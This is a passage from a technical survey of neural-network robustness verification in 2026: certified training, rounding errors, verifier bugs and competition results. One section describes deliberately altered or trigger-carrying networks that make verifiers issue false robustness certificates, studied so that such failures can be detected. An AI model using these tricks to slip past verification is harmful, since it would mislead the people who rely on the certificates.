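The two ImageNet rows describe different networks, which Hu and colleagues trained for different radii. Training for the larger radius reduced ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy eventually fell as the networks grew, unless the training set included generated images. This suggests that these datasets are too small for the larger networks.

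### Certified training

Certified training uses an ordinary architecture but trains the weights so that simple bounds are tight enough to prove robustness. Adversarial training computes the loss at an input found by an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst input. Certified training also computes a loss from sound bounds on the logits, which overestimates the worst-case loss.

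At ε = 0.5 in the running example, the smallest margin is 0.2 and interval arithmetic gives −0.3. The usual classification loss for two classes is ln(1 + exp(−m)), so an attack that finds the worst input gives 0.598 and the interval bound gives 0.854. One current method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α)·0.598 + α·0.854.

Training to reduce the interval term favours networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact. For example, replacing class A's logit with ReLU(x₁) leaves the smallest margin at 0.7 − ε, and interval arithmetic now computes it exactly. But this network ignores x₂ and predicts class B at (0, 1), where the original predicts class A. If x₂ carries useful information, the new network is easier to verify but less accurate.

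De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that training methods use interval bounds, even though tighter bounds exist, because tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise. The best weight on the interval term depends on ε. For a related method that averages margins instead of losses, the weight on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

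Training only on interval bounds lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, it gives 67.49% ordinary accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) reached 79.21% ordinary and 65.08% certified accuracy by first training a teacher network on attacks alone. They then trained a second network to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked inputs while keeping its own interval bounds tight.

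Certified training still needs a verifier afterwards. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, and De Palma allowed branch and bound up to 600 seconds per image. De Palma's longest verification run, on ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, took about 12 days on one GPU. The certificate is deterministic and covers the network itself. Interval bounds pass through max-pooling directly, and the verifier can ignore a final softmax.

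### Attacks as upper limits

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly throughout the perturbation set. As with the robust radius, a verifier and an attack can bound it. Certified accuracy is the lower bound, and the share of images still classified correctly under a strong attack is the upper bound, because each successful attack rules out one image. The gap between the bounds consists of images for which the verifier found no proof and the attack found no misclassification.

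Melis and colleagues report both limits, with AutoAttack as the attack. The perturbation set here limits the change in each pixel value separately:

| Dataset and ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified (lower limit) | Survives attack (upper limit) | Teacher's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.83% |
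| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 41.99% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% |

The two limits are at most 3.3 points apart for the student networks, so they determine the true robust accuracy quite precisely. They are much less informative for the teachers, because the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten images per teacher, even with 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images per dataset and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although 73.26% of all test images survived the attack. These teachers may well be more robust than their students, but current verifiers cannot prove it.

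Two networks can be ranked with certainty only if one's lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. The student for MNIST at 0.3 ranks above its teacher, because its certified 93.98% exceeds the teacher's upper limit of 93.83%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network for per-pixel changes, certifies 40.39%, so it is more robust than the student, whose upper limit is 36.69%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, SortNet certifies only 18.18%. De Palma followed the field's common practice of tuning settings on the evaluation images, so small differences between training methods are weak evidence that one is better.

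Such comparisons require the same norm and the same radius. LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is for a Euclidean radius of 36/255, while the student's 65.08% is for a per-pixel limit of 2/255. The Euclidean radius lets a single pixel value change by 36/255, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only 0.65/255. The per-pixel limit lets every value change by 2/255 at once, but none by more. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so the two percentages do not show which network is more robust.

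### The methods side by side

| Method | Function certified | Perturbations | Cost | Certainty | Max-pooling | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers, branch and bound | The network as trained | Usually a limit per pixel | Exponential in the worst case | Proof; complete for ReLU and max-pooling | Exact cases or linear bounds | Deleted at the end, relaxed inside |
| Zonotopes | The network as trained | Usually a limit per pixel | One pass with a growing list of variables | Proof, but incomplete without splitting | Relaxed, for example as ReLUs | Deleted at the end, relaxed inside |
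| Star sets | The network as trained | Any bounded set with flat sides | Linear programs; exponential if exact | Proof; complete if exact | Split or relaxed | Deleted at the end, relaxed inside |
| Randomised smoothing | A vote over noisy copies | Euclidean length, with Gaussian noise | Often 10,000 to 100,000 queries per input | Statistical, for example 99.9% confidence | No restriction | No restriction |
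| Lipschitz-constrained network | A specially designed network | The norm chosen at design | One forward pass per input | Proof, often with a small radius | Allowed; constant 1 for separate pools | Not needed at the end; standard attention excluded |
| Certified training | A network trained for easy proofs | Usually a limit per pixel | Longer training, then a verifier | Proof from the verifier | Interval bounds in training | Deleted at the end for verification |

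## When a verdict can be trusted

A verifier can report a false proof even if its algorithm is correct. The algorithm usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. The verifier also rounds its own calculations and may contain bugs.

### How rounding changes a sum

Most image classifiers run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32), which stores about seven significant digits. Rounding normally changes a result by at most one part in 17 million. But near 10 million, float32 can represent only whole numbers, so the sum of 10,000,000, 0.4 and −10,000,000 depends on the order of addition:

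(10,000,000 + 0.4) − 10,000,000 = 10,000,000 − 10,000,000 = 0

(10,000,000 − 10,000,000) + 0.4 = 0 + 0.4 = 0.4

Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof. In the running example, suppose the network adds 10 million to the pooled value p and the output layer subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the outputs don't change, so the network is still robust at ε = 0.6, and a complete verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would report it as robust. In float32, the logit of class A at (1, 0) is still 1, but at (0.4, 0) it is 0 instead of 0.4, so class B wins with 0.3.

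### False certificates built from rounding errors

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes several earlier attacks of this kind. Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny error changes the class. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden triggers that a complete verifier missed. Szász and colleagues built networks triggered by features of the computing environment, such as the order in which the software adds numbers.

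Lipschitz certifiers seemed less vulnerable because their constant K usually overstates how fast the margin can fall. Murray tested whether this slack absorbs the rounding errors, using the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions. Searching along the decision boundaries of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 false certificates for each, with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. A search over images with ordinary pixel values found none at the usual radii, such as a Euclidean distance of 0.3 for MNIST.

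The result changed when Murray altered the weights. Adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and cancelling it in the output layer, increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. But 24 of these certificates were false, because the search found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images). The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

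Float32 rounding is unlikely to invalidate a certificate at a useful radius for a network trained in the ordinary way, unless the smallest margin is close to zero. Rounding is a serious risk if the user got the network from someone with a reason to cheat.

### A Lipschitz certificate that accounts for rounding

A larger constant K cannot solve the problem, because a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. The certifier approves an input x if, for every rival class,

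m(x) − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m(x) is the lead over that rival as the deployed network computes it. E₁ limits the rounding error in this lead at x, and E₂ limits it throughout the perturbation set. The exact lead at x is at least m(x) − E₁. Moving to another input in the set lowers the exact lead by at most Kε, and rounding there lowers it by at most another E₂.

The certifier computes both error limits layer by layer. A layer can magnify the error it receives by about the norm of its weight matrix, and it adds a new error proportional to the size of the numbers it sums. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format. In the altered running example, adding 10 million can cause an error of 0.5, so E₁ + E₂ is at least 1, which exceeds the margin of 0.7. The certifier therefore rejects the input at every ε. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray's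 searches had found.

The table shows the share of test inputs that the certifier approves. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic (float64) and uses the measured values to tighten the error limits.

| Dataset | Ignoring network rounding | Including it | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
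| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10, which combines large inputs with a small radius of 0.141, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input. The size of the network does not explain the loss, because the network for 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses little.

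These networks have 5 to 12 hidden layers with at most 1,024 neurons each. Certifying an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network that takes between 5 seconds and just over three minutes. The certifier approves no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic. The theory covers only activation functions that act on one value at a time, so it excludes max-pooling, even though taking a maximum introduces no rounding error.

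### Bugs in verifiers

Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in an earlier Lipschitz certifier. To exploit the first, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next. This leaves the outputs of a ReLU network unchanged, but the certifier computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. At a Euclidean radius of 1.58, it reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

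The second flaw made the certifier approve any input whose logits were all equal, at every radius. The third was a rounding error that produced a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with tiny weights.

Solver-based verifiers also depend on the accuracy of their solvers. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) points out that rounding may cause a linear-programming solver to wrongly report that a set of constraints has no solution. In an exact encoding, this error would produce a false proof of robustness.

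### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

When two verifiers disagree, *DelBugV* (2023) runs the network on the reported counterexample to identify the faulty verifier. It then shrinks the network so that developers can find the cause of the bug more easily.

Rounding complicates the test when the margin is close to zero. Earlier editions of the annual competition accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The running example is robust at ε = 0.69995, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, (0.3, 0) would pass as a counterexample even though it lies just outside the perturbation set.

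Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026, which require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers recompute the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, instead of using the outputs that the tool reports. If the recomputed outputs also satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and shows that any tool that reported a proof was wrong. If they miss by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its counterexample does not count against other tools.

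At ε = 0.69995, the input (0.30005, 0) falls into this second category because its margin is 0.00005. A tool would earn 10 points for either returning this input or proving robustness.

ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the rules cannot settle every borderline case. In the altered running example at ε = 0.6, ONNX Runtime would confirm (0.4, 0) as a counterexample, and the competition would penalise a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic.

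### Hidden counterexamples

A false proof of robustness goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench therefore tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks miss. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to misclassify the planted point by only a small margin, because a larger margin made the point easier to find. They also included inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every proof was wrong.

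They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. These are all the networks on which a verifier "proved" robustness despite a planted counterexample, with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT set to split neurons:

| Network | Planted counterexamples | False proofs by α,β-CROWN | By NeuralSAT | By Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-pooling, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average-pooling, second | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
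| Tanh activations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, first | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, second | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because both compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. Its code assumed that neighbouring pools never overlap or leave gaps, and it silently returned wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed this. Agreement between verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

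In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) says so openly. A tool could therefore avoid penalties by never reporting a proof. The 2026 edition had 60 problems, apparently of both kinds:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
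| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not show which mistakes α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made. The tool Agate received 955 penalties across the main track, and its developer attributes part of the poor result to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

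This was α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the main track, compared with 3,164 correct answers. But the 2026 SoundnessBench networks contain neither pooling nor softmax, and the original set has average-pooling and attention but no max-pooling. The benchmark therefore cannot reveal bugs in the code for max-pooling.

### An unexplained result on vision transformers

In the competition's vision transformer benchmark, tools try to prove robustness on 200 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1/255. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for all 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20.

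ACT received no penalty because no tool reported a counterexample. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence that ACT's proofs are correct, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed every image for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. According to the benchmark's description, it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for 100% of a vision transformer benchmark. The same team had filtered that benchmark, so no participant found a counterexample, but Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound.

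ACT's other results also give reason for doubt. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses convolutional networks, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark with distorted digits, ACT proved all 64 robust cases but found a counterexample in only one of the eight cases that had one. It also received seven penalties, which must be for the other seven cases. ACT may have falsely declared those cases robust, or it may have returned invalid counterexamples, which would give the same totals.

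However, all 200 images may really be robust, and ACT may have a better method for transformers. ACT also includes a check that compares the computed bounds with values from sample runs of the network. This can detect some errors, but it misses a wrong bound if no sample exceeds it.

Ladner and colleagues list the result without explaining it, so the question remains open. Running ACT on the two SoundnessBench transformers, which have 20 planted counterexamples, would be a useful test. ACT did not enter the 2026 SoundnessBench category.

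### Outward rounding

A verifier can make its own calculations safe from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network, it must also widen the bounds by the largest rounding error that could occur when the network runs.

ERAN's GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs, does both. Murray tested it on five image classifiers and measured the share of images that were correctly classified and certified. Accounting for rounding did not reduce this share for networks running in float64. For float32, the share fell from 97.09% to 90.46% on the MNIST classifier and to at most 0.02% on the other four. A more lenient setting, which counted only part of the network's rounding, still reduced the share on CIFAR-10 from 41.26% to 3.00%. GPUPoly adds an allowance for every multiplication, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. With the lenient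 setting, it took 0.09 to 0.55 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

The networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's own method in the comparison. But GPUPoly had the advantage of a smaller perturbation set to cover.

Other tools that account for the network's rounding have handled only smaller networks. Murray reports that FMIPVerify, which uses MILP, was tested on 7×7-pixel images. Manino and colleagues translated networks with up to 170,000 parameters into C for general program verifiers, which solved few of the problems. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both for the network and their own calculations.

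### Proof certificates

A verifier can also output a certificate that a separate, much simpler program checks. Users then need to trust only the checker. In the running example at ε = 0.6, a counterexample would have to satisfy

a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≥ 0.4, a₁ ≤ 0.3, a₂ ≤ 0.3.

The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0.6 ≥ 0.8, which is false. The checker can confirm this with a few exact additions, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

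A solver that rounds might return 1.0001 instead of the first 1. The variables then don't fully cancel, but the checker can use their known ranges to bound what remains. Here the constraints would require a number no greater than 0.60003 to be at least 0.79998, which is impossible, so the proof still holds.

For branch and bound, the certificate must contain multipliers for every final case, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set. Certificates can be very large because each split adds a final case, and some CIFAR-10 networks in the branching experiments needed tens of thousands of splits per problem on average. The certificate must also justify the neuron ranges. Max-pooling only adds more cases, but a softmax inside the network requires proven upper and lower bounds on exponentials.

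Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are limited to one underlying verifier and cannot test most others. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal. Even a correct certificate does not account for rounding in the deployed network if its constraints describe exact arithmetic.

### Formally verified certifiers

The most thorough remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct, which includes checking the rules it uses to bound each type of layer. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) provides a language for writing these rules and checks them automatically. When errors were inserted into the rules of existing verifiers, such as replacing a maximum with a minimum, it detected unsoundness in every operation, usually in less than a second for simple operations. The tests covered affine layers with 2,048 inputs and max-pools with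 10, which is enough for the usual 2×2 and 3×3 pools.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a method that proves that a certifier's rule is correct for every network within set size limits. If the proof fails, the method returns values from which one can construct a network that breaks the rule. Even when the rule is correct, a verdict can still be wrong if a programmer implements the rule incorrectly, for example by relying on an unstated assumption about pool sizes.

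Tobler and colleagues verified the code of an entire Lipschitz certifier with Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against its specification. They estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so they chose a method that needs little code. The hardest part is computing the norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so it can make the Lipschitz constant too small.

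The verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm. It then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose norm is the square of the original, computes the same quantity and takes a square root. Each further round repeats the replacement and takes one more square root. For the first layer of the running example, the norm is √2, about 1.414. The bound starts at 2 and falls to 1.682 after one round, 1.542 after two and 1.4143 after twelve.

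Tobler and colleagues evaluated the certifier on three image classifiers with 8 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. The one-off calculation is slow because it uses exact fractions. Murray reports that it takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs. Murray's version instead runs Gram iteration in float64, with a proven limit on its rounding error, and takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

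Murray checked the theory behind this version with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it is not formally verified. Users therefore have to choose between verified code that ignores rounding in the deployed network and unverified code that accounts for it.

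## How far verifiers scale in 2026

The annual competition gives the broadest picture of what current verifiers can prove, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report that the main track of the 2026 edition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The proposer of each benchmark sets its time limits, which normally may total at most six hours. Tools therefore had 20 seconds for each sentence-classification instance, but 20 minutes on average for each VGG-16 instance.

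Teams could choose from three types of rented server. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a server with a 24 GB GPU, and the other three ran on a server with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

The organisers give every benchmark the same weight. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it, the others score in proportion, and a negative total counts as zero. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances, but 86 penalties for wrong answers reduced its score for that benchmark from 89 to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

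| Tool (place) | Score out of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck (2) | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT (3) | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT (4) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| NNV (5) | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 (59%) |
| SuperSimple (9) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

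α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 instances in the smaller extended track. One of these apparently earned points for opposite answers. On 50 instances about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, and nobody received a penalty. The tolerance for borderline counterexamples permits this.

The 94% overstates how well verifiers handle image classifiers. Seven benchmarks test only image classifiers, against pixel changes to photographs or digits. On these, α,β-CROWN solved 704 of 903 instances (78%), compared with 2,460 of 2,470 on the rest of the main track. Almost a third of the main track is sentence classification, where the network has 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs. A language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into numbers, but the proof does not cover that step.

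### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines methods from earlier verifiers, including zonotopes, star sets, MILP and optimised ReLU slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

In its first entry, Vibecheck had or shared the best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. It received no penalties in the main track, which shows only that no other tool refuted its proofs. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and proposed the VGG-16 benchmark, which Vibecheck did not win.

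### Networks with max-pooling

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. No verifier found a counterexample.

These proofs do not show that verifiers can handle VGG-16 under the usual perturbations. The instances perturb anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and Ladner and colleagues do not report how many there are of each kind or the values of ε. A single-pixel change leaves most of the network's early neurons constant. At least one proof covers changes to all the input values, but possibly only for a very small ε.

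The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks with max-pooling and between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. It tests three images per network at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness levels out of 255, which gives 45 instances. No tool proved any of them robust. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. A counterexample at one radius also holds at every larger radius, so the nine unresolved instances probably have small radii.

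In these binarised networks, the main obstacle is probably the sign function rather than max-pooling. This function replaces the ReLU and outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for all others. If a neuron's input can cross zero, an arbitrarily small change can make its output jump by 2. At zero, any convex relaxation must include every output from −1 to 1, so the error is large even when the input range is tiny.

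Two benchmarks in the extended track also use max-pooling. One involves an object detector. Four tools solved all 39 instances in that benchmark, 11 of them by proof, but only two of the detector's inputs can vary. The other benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million inputs, and all six of its instances have counterexamples.

The competition therefore provides little evidence about how verifiers handle ordinary ReLU classifiers with max-pooling when every pixel can change. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested four complete verifiers on such networks, at default settings with a one-hour limit per query. At ε = 0.012, α,β-CROWN solved 128 of 400 queries about MNIST networks with max-pooling, compared with 2,247 of 2,500 for MNIST networks with only ReLUs. MN-BaB solved 115 of the 400, BaDNB 85 and Marabou 5. On a CIFAR-10 network with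 max-pooling, MN-BaB found 64 counterexamples in 100 queries, and no tool proved robustness for any query.

More time would probably not have helped α,β-CROWN much. The queries it solved took 0.4 seconds on average, so none can have taken even a minute of the hour allowed. The tested versions are several years old, but no later study of this breadth covers max-pooling.

### Networks with softmax

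The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two and three layers, and three attention heads each. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which becomes an affine function after training. They also divided each image into large patches, so attention compares only 4 patches in one network and 16 in the other.

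At ε = 1/255, with 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer instances and left the other 77 unresolved. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but there are reasons to doubt them. α,β-CROWN resolved every VGG-16 instance, even though VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers.

Verifiers can handle larger transformers if few inputs vary. The cGAN benchmark combines an image generator with a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The models have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but only five inputs vary. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances.

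### Comparison with earlier years

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT came second that year and PyRAT third. The scores themselves are not comparable between the two years, because each depends on the best competing tool and on the choice of benchmarks. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the number of ranked tools from 7 to 13. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year among their ideas for future competitions.

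When Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu benchmark's properties in 2017, verification took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. These are α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks:

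| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexamples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel to 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
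| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Fully connected classifiers (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07–0.08 million | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of inputs that vary matters more, because splitting input ranges is practical only for a few inputs. When thousands of inputs vary, a verifier has to split neurons instead, and the amount of computation depends on how many neurons are unstable.

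Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built a benchmark, ReluSplitter, on this fact. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. The running example shows how this is possible. At ε = 0.5, the value z = x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so its ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation. But z can also be written as

z = 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z).

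The inputs of both new ReLUs range over [−1, 1], so both are unstable. At z = 1, the triangle relaxation lets each of them output up to 0.5 instead of 0, so the right-hand side can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The relaxation is therefore no longer exact, even though the function is the same.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances. SuperSimple found the same 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs. It is a deliberately basic verifier by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, which runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches.

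Larger perturbations also make more neurons unstable, but very large ones are easy again if an attack quickly finds a counterexample.

Deeper networks are harder to verify because the range computed for each neuron includes errors from all earlier layers. Training can offset this. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, yet α,β-CROWN solved 80% of their instances, probably because their developers trained them with CROWN bounds. No benchmark varies only the depth, so the competition results don't isolate its effect.

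The NP-hardness of verification had little effect at this scale. Four tools solved every instance of a benchmark that encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof.

### Limits even after certified training

Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

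| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

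Verification times out on too many images to tell which network is more robust. At a perturbation radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's. But if every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

On CIFAR-10, there were far fewer timeouts at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255. The training method probably explains this, since training for a larger ε usually puts more weight on interval bounds. Simple bounds are then enough to decide more of the images, but accuracy is much lower. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255.

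For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them: two under 10 seconds, two from 10 to 100 seconds, three from 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three timeouts. The limit was now about six minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN had already solved 42 of the instances under a longer limit, so the 38 may all be among them, with none from the 18 earlier timeouts.

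Only the proofs were difficult. SuperSimple's PGD attack found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two best tools found, but SuperSimple did not complete any proofs.

### How the choice of instances affects the results

The share of instances a tool solves depends on how the instances were chosen, so it does not estimate the share of images the tool could verify. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 certified-training queries but only 63% of the 60 chosen for the competition. The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple therefore has no proofs on these benchmarks, although bound propagation without branching would verify many ordinary test images. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so results there no longer separate good verifiers from basic ones.

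Participants also propose many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. These proposals do not seem to have decided the result, since α,β-CROWN had the best score, sometimes tied, on 21 benchmarks, and the other three were all ones its own team had proposed or co-proposed. On one of those three, the vision transformer benchmark, ACT's disputed proofs reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5.

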